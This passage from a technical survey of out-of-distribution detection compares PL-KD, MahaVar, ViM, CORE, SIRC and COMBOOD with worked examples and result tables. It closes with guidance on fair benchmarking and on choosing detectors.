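Suppose the teacher gives a somewhat fox-like dog the probabilities 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for fox, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for car. Removing dog and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives about 0.67 for fox, 0.27 for wolf and 0.07 for car. Removing fox as well gives 0.80 for wolf and 0.20 for car, so the student has to learn that wolf is four times as likely as car, even though together they had only 10% of the original probability.

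The PL-KD paper uses this image to compare several losses. The table shows how much higher each loss is for three imperfect students than for one that copies the teacher exactly. A negative number means the loss rewards the deviation.

| Student's deviation from the teacher | Cross-entropy | RankOOD's order loss | Self-distillation | PL-KD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps wolf and fox | 0 | −0.789 | 0.110 | 0.454 |
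| Gives wolf, fox and car 0.10 each | 0 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.543 |
| Is overconfident (dog at 0.913) | −0.266 | 0.317 | 0.230 | 0.501 |

RankOOD rewards swapping wolf and fox because wolf usually comes second for dogs. Self-distillation and PL-KD both give the exact copy the lowest loss. PL-KD's penalties are two to six times as large as self-distillation's, but the size alone means little because multiplying the self-distillation loss by a constant would also increase its penalties. A more informative difference is that self-distillation penalizes overconfidence more than twice as much as a wrong order, while PL-KD penalizes the two about equally.

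### Results for PL-KD

In the PL-KD paper, Denipitiyage and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs. The table gives near-OOD FPR95 with LogitGap (the average gap between the top logit and the rest), then accuracy on ID images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 61.3% / 95.1% | 54.7% / 77.3% | 54.8% / 86.4% |
| RankOOD | 36.4% / 94.1% | 59.5% / 72.3% | 54.2% / 84.7% |
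| Self-distillation | 31.3% / 94.9% | 54.5% / 77.5% | 54.2% / 86.6% |
| Order loss with each image's own order | 35.5% / 93.4% | 54.4% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 87.3% |
| PL-KD | 30.1% / 94.7% | 53.1% / 77.6% | 51.6% / 87.5% |

PL-KD has the lowest FPR95 on all three datasets, but self-distillation alone accounts for 30.0 of its 31.2 percentage points of improvement on CIFAR-10. That improvement is also measured from an unusually bad starting point, the ordinary network scored with LogitGap. The same network scored with MSP has an FPR95 of 48.2%, so someone using MSP would lower it by 18 points rather than 31 by switching to PL-KD and LogitGap.

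On CIFAR-100, the gains are too small to be sure of. The paper's appendix lists ordinary training at 54.0% instead of 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points over three runs. Compared with 54.0%, self-distillation is slightly worse and PL-KD is only 0.9 points better. On ImageNet-200, the gain is about 3 points, with standard deviations of around 0.3.

RankOOD loses accuracy on every dataset. The paper lists its accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 72.3% in the near-OOD results, 77.3% in the far-OOD results and 72.4% in the appendix. The 77.3% is probably a copying error, because accuracy on ID images can't depend on the OOD data and 77.3% is also the figure for ordinary training. Giving each image its own order restores the accuracy on CIFAR-100, as expected from the Afghan hound example, but lowers it further on CIFAR-10.

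For far-OOD data, PL-KD cuts FPR95 from 41.7% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10, and self-distillation cuts it to 20.0%. On ImageNet-200, self-distillation does slightly better than PL-KD, at 28.7% against 29.1%. PL-KD can also build on other training methods. When the teacher and student are trained with outlier exposure, it lowers near-OOD FPR95 from 20.1% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100.

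### Better detection without reading the order

LogitGap ignores the order of the classes that were not predicted, so PL-KD's results with it show that training on those classes helps, but not that a detector benefits from checking their order.

The PL-KD paper's appendix also reports results for RankOOD's score, which does check the order. With PL-KD training on CIFAR-10, the score's near-OOD FPR95 is 41.4%, worse than LogitGap's 30.1%. On CIFAR-100, it is worse than LogitGap on near-OOD data but better on far-OOD data for all five training methods, a pattern similar to ExCeL's. On ImageNet-200, it beats LogitGap only for networks trained with RankOOD. The test isn't completely fair, because the score assumes one order per class, while PL-KD is designed to let the order vary between images.

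Some of the improvement seems to come from the size of the logits. After PL-KD training, the top logit for CIFAR-10 photos was about 30, compared with about 9 after ordinary training. A larger scale alone wouldn't improve detection, but the gap between CIFAR-10 photos and house numbers also widened.

Such large logits can severely worsen MSP's FPR95. On CIFAR-10, MSP's near-OOD FPR95 after PL-KD training was 100% in every run, although its AUROC was still 87.6%. Rounding would explain this, because if more than 5% of the OOD images have a top probability that rounds to exactly 1, no threshold can catch 95% of them without also flagging every ID image.

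### Why OOD inputs might reverse the order

The PL-KD paper also offers a theory of why the order might reveal OOD inputs. It splits each class's features into local features (found only in that class), features shared with related classes, and background. An OOD input happens to have a weakened version of one class's local features, but none of the shared ones. A linear layer on these features learns, with a squared loss, to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

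Take the classes dog, wolf and car. Dogs and wolves each have a local feature of strength 1 and share another feature of strength 1, while cars share nothing with them. If the noise variance and the penalty on large weights add up to 1/3, the theory's formulas give these weights:

| Feature | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Car logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local to dogs | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Shared by dogs and wolves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

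The shared feature raises the wolf logit because wolves have it. Dogs have it too, so the layer needs a negative weight on the dogs' local feature to keep the wolf logit low for dogs. The car logit needs no such correction.

| Input | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Car logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog (both features) | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 |
| OOD input with 80% of the dogs' local feature | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
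| Coyote, with the shared feature as well | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |

Wolf comes before car for a real dog, but after car for the OOD input in the second row. The theory predicts that such inputs reverse the usual order of the non-target classes on average, because the classes most closely related to the target get the most negative logits.

Denipitiyage and colleagues caution that noise can hide this signal after ordinary training. If the noise variance in the example is 1/6, wolf ranks above car for 68% of real dogs and 36% of the OOD inputs, so this comparison alone would detect OOD inputs poorly.

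They also prove that self-distillation strengthens the signal. The student's wolf logit includes a small share of the teacher's dog logit, which is larger for real dogs than for OOD inputs. To a first approximation, this makes the gaps between non-target logits better at separating ID from OOD inputs, but doesn't improve the gaps between the target logit and the others. LogitGap averages the second kind of gap, so the theory doesn't explain its large improvement on CIFAR-10. The theory also doesn't cover PL-KD's loss.

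The proofs assume equally common classes, orthogonal features, and a linear layer on fixed features, whereas real networks learn their features and usually train with cross-entropy. The assumption about OOD inputs matters most. The coyote in the last row has the feature that dogs and wolves share, so the network ranks the classes in the normal order for a dog, and a detector that checks the order would not flag it.

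## Using distances to every class and combining them with confidence

The Mahalanobis score keeps only the distance to the nearest class mean, much as MSP keeps only the largest probability. Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, wolf, cat and truck produces these squared distances for two images:

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Truck | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
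| Second | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18.75 |

Both images are at distance 20 from their nearest class, so the Mahalanobis score can't separate them. But the first image is far closer to dog than to any other class, while the second is almost as close to the other classes as to its nearest class.

MahaVar, which Kim and Yoon proposed in May 2026, adds the variance of the distances to the score:

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

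The method uses the distances from Mahalanobis++, which first scales every feature vector to length 1. With α = 0.05, the first image scores −20 + 15 = −5 and the second scores −20 + 0.9 = −19.1. The variance does not depend on which class each distance belongs to, so swapping the distances to wolf and truck leaves it unchanged.

### What the variance measures

Kim and Yoon found that ID images are typically close to one class and about equally far from all the others, a pattern that is less clear in OOD images. Neural collapse would produce this pattern in ID images. If the C class means are equally spaced, with a squared distance of K² between any two, an image exactly at its class mean has one squared distance of 0 and C − 1 squared distances of K². The variance of these squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C², and Kim and Yoon prove that it stays close to this value for images near their class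 mean.

However, the variance can be the same whether or not the distances have a sharp minimum. For example, suppose three class means lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. A feature vector at one of the means has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3. A vector on the circle halfway between two means has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. The variance is 2 in both cases, although the second vector is equally close to two classes.

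A formula in the paper explains why. With equally spaced means of length R (measured from the overall mean) and feature vectors of length 1,

Var_c[d_c] = 4R²ρ / (C − 1)

where ρ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the directions separating the class means. The variance falls only when part of the vector points out of those directions. Kim and Yoon compared the average ρ of ID and OOD images in 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, and it was higher for ID images every time.

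Their experiments with fewer classes fit this reading too. When they added the gap between the two smallest distances instead of the variance on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the tuned weight for the gap was zero. The tuned weight for the variance was also zero when they computed it over only the 100 nearest classes or fewer. If the sharp minimum were the useful signal, a few nearby classes should have been enough.

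The paper also proves that an ID image has a higher variance than an OOD image whose feature vector is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the OOD image's cosine with each mean must be below about 0.03, even if ID images sit exactly at their class means. The nearest-class distance already ranks such images correctly, so the theorem doesn't explain an improvement on near-OOD images. A second theorem drops the near-perpendicular requirement but assumes that the feature vectors of ID images lie entirely in the directions separating the class means, which Kim and Yoon call an idealized limit.

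ViT-B can't meet the assumption of equal spacing on ImageNet, because it has too few feature dimensions for 1,000 classes.

### How much MahaVar improves on Mahalanobis++

The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over the OOD datasets.

| ID data and network | Feature dimensions | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 512 | 90.80% / 49.64% | 91.12% / 45.56% |
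| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.75% / 70.33% | 83.80% / 68.03% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 87.05% / 45.11% | 88.24% / 41.27% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 1,024 | 88.29% / 48.26% | 89.49% / 44.50% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 768 | 87.90% / 48.90% | 88.20% / 48.45% |

ViT-B gains the least of the ImageNet networks, as the theory predicts. But AUROC also rises by only 0.32 points on CIFAR-10, even though 512 dimensions are far more than ten classes need, so having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee a large gain.

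The CIFAR-10 average also hides large changes in both directions. FPR95 fell from 28.68% to 8.87% on handwritten digits but rose from 60.15% to 83.94% on house numbers.

Choosing α for MahaVar requires OOD data, which Kim and Yoon acknowledge is rarely available in deployment. They took validation images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks. Both datasets also supplied test images. They chose values of α from 0.015 to 0.1. On the ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%, because the variance alone is a poor score, averaging 59.91% AUROC on ImageNet.

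Dividing the variance by the nearest-class distance avoids the need for α. On the ResNet-50, the only network it was tested on, this ratio reached an AUROC of 88.40% and an FPR95 of 39.96%, slightly better than the tuned sum.

### ViM: an extra logit for unusual features

MahaVar combines two summaries of the same distances. Another approach is to combine a distance with the classifier's confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which adds a logit for an imaginary "OOD" class. The method has four steps:

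1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the biases drop out of the logits.
2. Find the D directions that account for most of the training features' squared length. D is 1,000 if there are more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise.
3. For a new image, take the part of the feature vector outside these directions, called the residual r, and measure its length.
4. Multiply the length by a constant α to get the extra logit, and apply softmax to all C + 1 logits. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

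This probability depends only on the difference between the extra logit and the log-sum-exp of the ordinary ones. ViM therefore ranks images exactly as this sum does:

S(x) = energy score − α|r|

Wang and colleagues set α to the average top logit on training images divided by the average residual length, which makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the top logit. If the averages are 15 and 0.5, α is 30, and an image whose residual is twice the average length gets an extra logit of 30 instead of 15. With α = 1, the extra logit would rise only from 0.5 to 1, and ordinary differences in the energy score would hide the increase.

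The method needs no OOD data. But it matches only the averages of the residual lengths and top logits, and the influence of each on the ranking depends on how much it varies. If residual lengths vary by 50% and top logits by only 10%, the residual will dominate the ranking.

The table shows AUROC for a BiT network, a variant of ResNet, trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Textures | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Average of four datasets |
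| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 81.09% | 84.47% | 78.48% |
| Residual length alone | 97.66% | 76.76% | 84.14% |
| KL matching | 86.92% | 92.95% | 83.63% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33% | 85.70% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 98.92% | 89.30% | 90.91% |

ViM does better than both of its parts on each dataset. Its lead depends on how far the OOD images deviate from the main feature directions. The average residual length was 8.16 for textures but only 4.65 for the plants and animals, where KL matching did better than ViM. On a vision transformer, ViM's average AUROC was 96.23%, barely above the Mahalanobis distance's 96.02%.

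### CORE: the direction of the residual

ViM measures how long a residual is. CORE, from March 2026, checks which way it points. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the feature vector using the weight vector w_k of the predicted class k:

h = (h · w_k / |w_k|²) w_k + r

The first part determines the predicted class's logit, apart from the bias. The residual r is perpendicular to w_k and has no effect on that logit. For each class, CORE averages the residuals of training images with that label and scales the average to length 1, which gives a typical direction u_k. The score for a new image is the cosine between its residual and the typical direction for its predicted class:

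cos(r, u_k) = r · u_k / |r|

Suppose a classifier has three features, no biases, and the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 0) for cat. The typical residual direction for dogs is (0, 0, 1).

| Feature vector | Dog logit | Cat logit | Cosine with the typical direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 0, 3) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| (8, 0, −3) | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| (8, 3, 0) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The first two images have the same logits and therefore the same softmax vector, so no method that uses only the softmax vector can separate them. CORE can separate them because it also uses their residuals, which point in opposite directions.

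The third image's residual is also unusual for a dog, but here the difference shows up in the cat logit. Only the part of the feature vector that is perpendicular to every class's weight vector is undetectable by every softmax method, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they describe the residual as everything the classifier discards.

How much of the feature vector the last layer discards depends on the network. An ImageNet ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. ViT-B maps only 768 features to 1,000 logits, and almost certainly every direction affects them. Someone who knew ViT-B's weights could in principle recover the whole feature vector from the softmax vector and then compute CORE's cosine from it.

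Yet the cosine separated ID from OOD images more clearly in the transformers than in the convolutional networks. The average cosine was higher for ID than for OOD images by 0.27 on ViT-B and 0.33 on Swin-B, but by only 0.05 to 0.09 on the three convolutional networks. So at least on ViT-B, the softmax output still contains the signal that CORE uses, but the usual softmax scores don't capture it.

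### When one part of a sum swamps the other

CORE adds this cosine to the energy score. According to Yang and colleagues, energy typically ranges from 5 to 30, while a cosine is always between −1 and 1. Suppose that on ID images, energy has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4, and the cosine has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Image | Energy | Cosine | Plain sum | Sum after standardizing |
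| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 13 | 0.65 | 13.65 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| OOD | 17 | 0.10 | 17.10 | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 |

The OOD image's cosine is five standard deviations below the mean, but the plain sum still ranks this image as more ID-like. Even a cosine of −1 would leave it ahead, with a sum of 16. Standardizing fixes this by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

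S(x) = (energy − μ_E) / σ_E + (cosine − μ_R) / σ_R

CORE estimates all four constants from ID training images, so it needs no OOD data. Its average AUROC fell from 84.9% to 82.1% without standardization. Rescaling both scores by their minimum and maximum instead gave 84.7%.

Standardizing gives the two parts similar influence on ID images, which isn't necessarily the best weighting. The exact weights mattered little for CORE, whose average AUROC stayed between 84.1% and 84.9% when energy was given anywhere from 30% to 70% of the total weight.

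The sum can miss an image with only one abnormal part, because an energy three standard deviations above the mean cancels a cosine three below it. Yang and colleagues say that the sum flags an image if either part is abnormal, but a rule that did this would take the lower of the two standardized scores. They tested a smoothed version of that rule, and it did slightly worse than the sum, at 83.8%.

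### CORE's results

The table shows average AUROC over eight OOD datasets per network.

| ID data and network | Energy | Cosine alone | CORE | Mahalanobis++ | ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 77.4% |
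| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 81.6% |

CORE does better than either of its parts on every network, but its gain over Mahalanobis++ is large only on the ResNet-50. CORE's average FPR95 was 59.2%, compared with 62.2% for Mahalanobis++ and 66.3% for energy.

CORE also takes little computation. It stores one direction per class and computes two dot products per image, and about 13 training images per class were enough on ImageNet. It is weaker on OOD images that closely resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 photos as OOD data for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, its AUROC was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this to residuals that point in the same directions as those of ID images.

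### SIRC: keeping the ability to catch wrong labels

Energy and distance can improve OOD detection while getting worse at spotting mislabeled ID images. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis (2022) introduced in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, aims to catch both. It starts from MSP and uses a second score F, computed from the features, mainly when F is unusually low:

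S(x) = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(F − a)/s))

F can be the negative of ViM's residual length, or the sum of the absolute feature values. The constant s is the standard deviation of F on ID images, and a is the mean of F on those images minus 3s. Choosing a and s requires no OOD data. Another version uses entropy instead of 1 − MSP.

| MSP | F at the ID mean | F 3 standard deviations below | F 6 standard deviations below |
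| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −8.4 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.20 | −2.1 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −0.0002 | −0.002 |

For ordinary values of F, the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks images almost exactly as MSP does and keeps MSP's ability to catch wrong labels. But an image with an MSP of 0.90 and an F six standard deviations below the mean ranks below an image with an MSP of 0.60 and an ordinary F.

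The last row shows that an OOD image with an MSP of 0.9999 still outranks an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.90, even when the OOD image's features are extremely unusual. If the MSP rounds to exactly 1, the score is 0 whatever F is. SIRC therefore can do little to detect OOD images with very high MSPs, though a standardized sum could catch them.

Xia and Bouganis tested the scores on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, then measured how many misclassified ID images and OOD images were also accepted.

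| Score | Wrong labels accepted | OOD images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% |
| Entropy | 54.05% | 38.24% |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.10% | 34.98% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.01% | 30.05% |

SIRC accepts fewer OOD images than MSP or entropy alone, and almost the same number of wrong labels. ViM accepts far more wrong labels. Xia and Bouganis argue that a linear sum has to lose some ability to catch wrong labels, because the residual is a poor guide to whether a label is right. But most of ViM's loss comes from replacing MSP with energy. The AUROC for telling correct labels from wrong ones was 90.41% for MSP, 82.05% for energy and 80.62% for ViM.

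SIRC also degrades less than ViM when the added score is misleading. On images from colonoscopy videos, residual length alone had an AUROC of 38.09%, worse than chance. Adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of OOD images accepted from 14.19% to 44.55%. Adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share only from 17.55% to 18.10%.

### COMBOOD: adding two distances

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines two distances and does not use the classifier's confidence. The first is the kNN distance, r_k, between last-layer feature vectors scaled to length 1. The second is a Mahalanobis distance, d_M, computed from much simpler measurements, the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. A single Gaussian is fitted to these values across all training images, without class labels. The values come from every layer and retain information about size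 that is lost when the last-layer features are scaled.

Apart from a constant, the score is

S(x) = −√n · log r_k − d_M²/2

where n is the number of feature dimensions. The second term is the log density of a Gaussian. Rajasekaran and colleagues say that they avoid a weighted sum because it would require ad hoc weights, but √n is itself a weight. A standard kNN density estimate in n dimensions is proportional to 1/r_k^n, so its logarithm would have the factor n instead.

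With 512 features, √n is about 22.6, so doubling the kNN distance lowers the score by 16, while doubling the Mahalanobis distance from 10 to 20 lowers it by 150. The formula doesn't standardize the two distances, so it doesn't adjust this balance to their spread on ID images.

Computing the score requires no OOD data. However, the covariance matrix needs a constant added to its diagonal, and Rajasekaran and colleagues chose 1 after comparing AUROC on the test sets for a range of values.

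In tests on CIFAR-100, COMBOOD had a higher far-OOD AUROC than kNN (85.86% versus 82.40%) but a lower near-OOD AUROC (78.76% versus 80.18%). On ImageNet, it improved both by about half a point.

Yang and colleagues retested COMBOOD against CORE and 15 other scores. COMBOOD had the highest AUROC on both CIFAR-100 networks, with 87.7% on the ResNet-18, but reached only 71.2% on ViT-B. They attribute the ViT-B result to weaknesses in COMBOOD's two distances, and report that the Mahalanobis part was no better than chance on house numbers with the ResNet-18. That is hard to reconcile with the combined score reaching 97.9% on the same test, compared with 85.8% for kNN alone.

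A shortage of data explains much of the failure on ViT-B. In the main ImageNet tests, every detector used only about 1% of the training images for setup. With the full training set, COMBOOD's AUROC on ViT-B rose to 83.7%, close to CORE's 85.1%.

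## Testing detectors and choosing one

A detector that ranks best on one network can do worse than others on a different network, as COMBOOD did on a ViT-B. Published rankings can suggest which detectors to try, but a builder still has to compare them on the network that will be deployed.

### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison should run every detector on the same trained network, because training changes the ranking. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Many detectors did well with the standard training recipe and worse with others. Accuracy didn't reliably predict detection performance either. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy through strong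 regularization, such as CutMix. If a detector comes with its own training method, the test should also combine that training with an existing score. Otherwise it's unclear whether the new training or the new score helped.

Settings such as ODIN's temperature or MahaVar's weight should be chosen using ID data, or OOD datasets not used in the test. Picking the best of many detectors on the test outliers is also a form of tuning. If 20 equally good detectors had independent measurement errors of 2 percentage points, the best one would look almost 4 points better than it is. Errors on the same images are correlated, so the real bias is smaller. A second set of outliers, held out until the choice is made, gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen detector's performance.

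Near-OOD and far-OOD results belong in separate columns, because an average over both depends on how many datasets of each kind the test includes. Even two categories may be too few. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight scores in the leading group on far-OOD data. When they moved some of that data into a middle category, one score led there and two others led on the remaining far-OOD data.

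Results also vary by chance between training runs and between samples of test images. Training with several seeds shows the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, for example, PL-KD's gain was no larger than this variation. For variation between test samples, Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that FPR95 is a simple proportion, so its standard error with n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n). With 655 images, that limit is 1.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends up to 3.9 points either way.

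Two detectors can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree matter. For example, one detector might accept 20 more of the 655 OOD images than the other, a gap of 3 percentage points. If they disagree on 60 images, split 40 to 20, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If they disagree on 200, split 110 to 90, it would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

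Wrong predictions on ID images need a separate test. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 ID photos correctly, and MSP ranks all 100 mistakes below the correct predictions. To accept 95% of the photos, the detector has to accept 50 of the mistakes, so its threshold falls below the score of every correct prediction and it accepts more OOD images. Comparing OOD images only with correctly labeled ID images avoids this, and the separate test can measure how well each score detects the mistakes.

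### Errors in the test labels

A test can also give misleading results if some of its images are wrongly labeled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. An earlier project relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. In a study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, two annotators independently checked each of these 2,597 images, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and photos of similar classes. A third annotator helped when the two disagreed. They concluded that 962 images showed an ImageNet class and 655 clearly showed something else, but they couldn't decide on the other 980. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray".

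Ordinary ImageNet tests count those 655 images as ID, which mainly worsens the results of good detectors. At a 95% acceptance rate, a detector may flag 2,500 of the 50,000 images. A very good one would flag nearly all 655, about a quarter of the 2,500. Its threshold would then be lower than with clean labels, so its FPR95 would be too high. Its AUROC couldn't exceed about 99.3%, assuming the mislabeled images score like other OOD images. The errors hardly affect a detector that accepts most of the 655.

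The opposite error, known classes among the OOD images, can do more damage. If one in ten OOD images shows a known class, even a perfect detector will have an FPR95 of about 9.5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the EVA02 network on 11 common OOD datasets that contain such images. When they used the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, FPR95 averaged 22.6%. On a cleaned sample from these 11 datasets, the best detector had an FPR95 of 12.2%. The datasets carry different weights in the two figures, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

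The 655 images make an extremely hard OOD test set, which Rozumnyi and colleagues call Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best detector on each of eight networks had an FPR95 between 64.4% and 80.2%, and on six of the eight it was a version of the Mahalanobis distance. For EVA02, the figure was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on the NINCO test set. Fi-ImageNet-1k is close to a worst case because people had already mistaken every image in it for a known class. More than half of the images show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed.

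Information about which unknown classes might turn up helped far more than a better score. Models like CLIP compare an image with the names of the classes, and one can add names of things that are not among the classes. The score is then the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_extra a(x, t))

Here a(x, t) is the exponential of the similarity between image x and name t, divided by a temperature. Averaged over eight such models, FPR95 was 77.8% with the best score that used no extra names, 58.6% with a language model's list of close relatives of each known class, and 13.8% with the true names of the 522 unknown classes in the test. Nobody has the true names in advance, but someone who knows a field well may be able to list some of them.

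### Twenty-two scores on four datasets

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier followed most of the rules above. They tuned every score on ID data only, trained with five seeds, and compared OOD images with correctly labeled ID images. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained a VGG-13, which is a convolutional network, from scratch in three different ways, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer.

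Half of the 22 scores use the logits or the softmax vector, among them MSP, MaxLogit, energy, GEN and several other entropies. The other half use the features. Four of these need a short explanation:

- CTM is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector.
- fDBD estimates how far the feature vector is from the boundaries between classes.
- NNGuide combines the classifier's confidence with similarity to the nearest training images.
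- PCA reconstruction error is the length of what remains of the feature vector after rebuilding it from a few principal components. A kernel version does the same after a nonlinear transformation.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that a detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all acceptance rates. For a fixed mix of correctly labeled ID images and OOD images, it ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

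They ranked the 22 scores within each test instead of averaging the AUGRC values, because these values differ greatly between datasets. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. If so, they compared every pair of scores with Conover's test. This gave a leading group containing the best score and others statistically indistinguishable from it and from one another. The table shows which scores were in the leading groups most often.

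| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching wrong labels | GEN, MSP, learned confidence outputs | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, MaxLogit, often NNGuide | Mixed, including PCA reconstruction error, ViM, MaxLogit and Mahalanobis++ |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM's residual length, ViM, pNML |

(pNML estimates how strongly the last layer's prediction would change if the new image, with an arbitrary label, joined the training data.)

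"Near" has a weaker meaning here than in OpenOOD. The six OOD datasets listed in the paper contain scenes, house numbers and textures, and the near group consists of those closest to the ID data. We therefore learn little from the study about unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as a new dog breed.

A score's absence from a leading group is also weak evidence against it. The 22 scores form 231 pairs, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct the pairwise tests for multiple comparisons. A correction would keep every member in its group but might add some of the excluded scores. The choice of measure matters less. With FPR95 instead of AUGRC, the same winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of cases, though the average group grew from 2.5 to 4.1 scores.

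Mahalanobis++ was rarely in a leading group on these small datasets, although it beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer. In another test, on ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried keeping only the features' highest-variance principal components before scoring. On the VGG-13, this improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. But in Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number test, the low-variance directions carried nearly all of the useful signal, so the effect of removing them needs to be tested.

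The 22 scores did not include KL matching, Igeood or ExCeL. None of the 22 compares the softmax vector with a class template or checks the order of the other classes, so the study can't show whether class identities help. The best evidence on that question is still KL matching's mixed results on other benchmarks.

### Predicting good detectors from neural collapse

The leading scores changed with the network, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether measurements of a network could predict which scores would lead, without any OOD data. They computed eight numbers from the training features and the last layer's weights. Six describe, separately for the class means and the weight vectors, how equal their lengths are and how evenly they are spaced. One compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. The last measures how closely the weights line up with the class means.

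These numbers differed sharply between the two networks. The alignment measure, which is 0 if weights and class means match perfectly and 2 if they are unrelated, was between 0.03 and 0.13 for the VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer. Close alignment and tight classes should favor CTM, because the feature vector of an ID image then points in almost the same direction as its class's weight vector, so the cosine between them is near 1.

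For each of the 22 scores, a logistic regression takes the eight numbers and gives the probability that the score belongs in the leading group. The network's shortlist contains every score with a probability of at least 50%. The regressions were fitted on VGG-13 networks and tested on ResNet-18 networks trained on the same datasets.

The table shows the regret, which is how much worse, in AUGRC, the best score on the shortlist was than the best of all 22. The random shortlists were the same size as the predicted ones, about eight scores.

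| OOD data | Always CTM, the best fixed choice | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist has 55% to 80% less regret than always using CTM. Random shortlists achieve at least half of that reduction, because they also get eight tries instead of one. The predicted shortlist has 36% less regret than the random ones on near-OOD and mid-OOD data, and 65% less on far-OOD data. Regret is calculated from the best of the eight, which a user would still have to pick.

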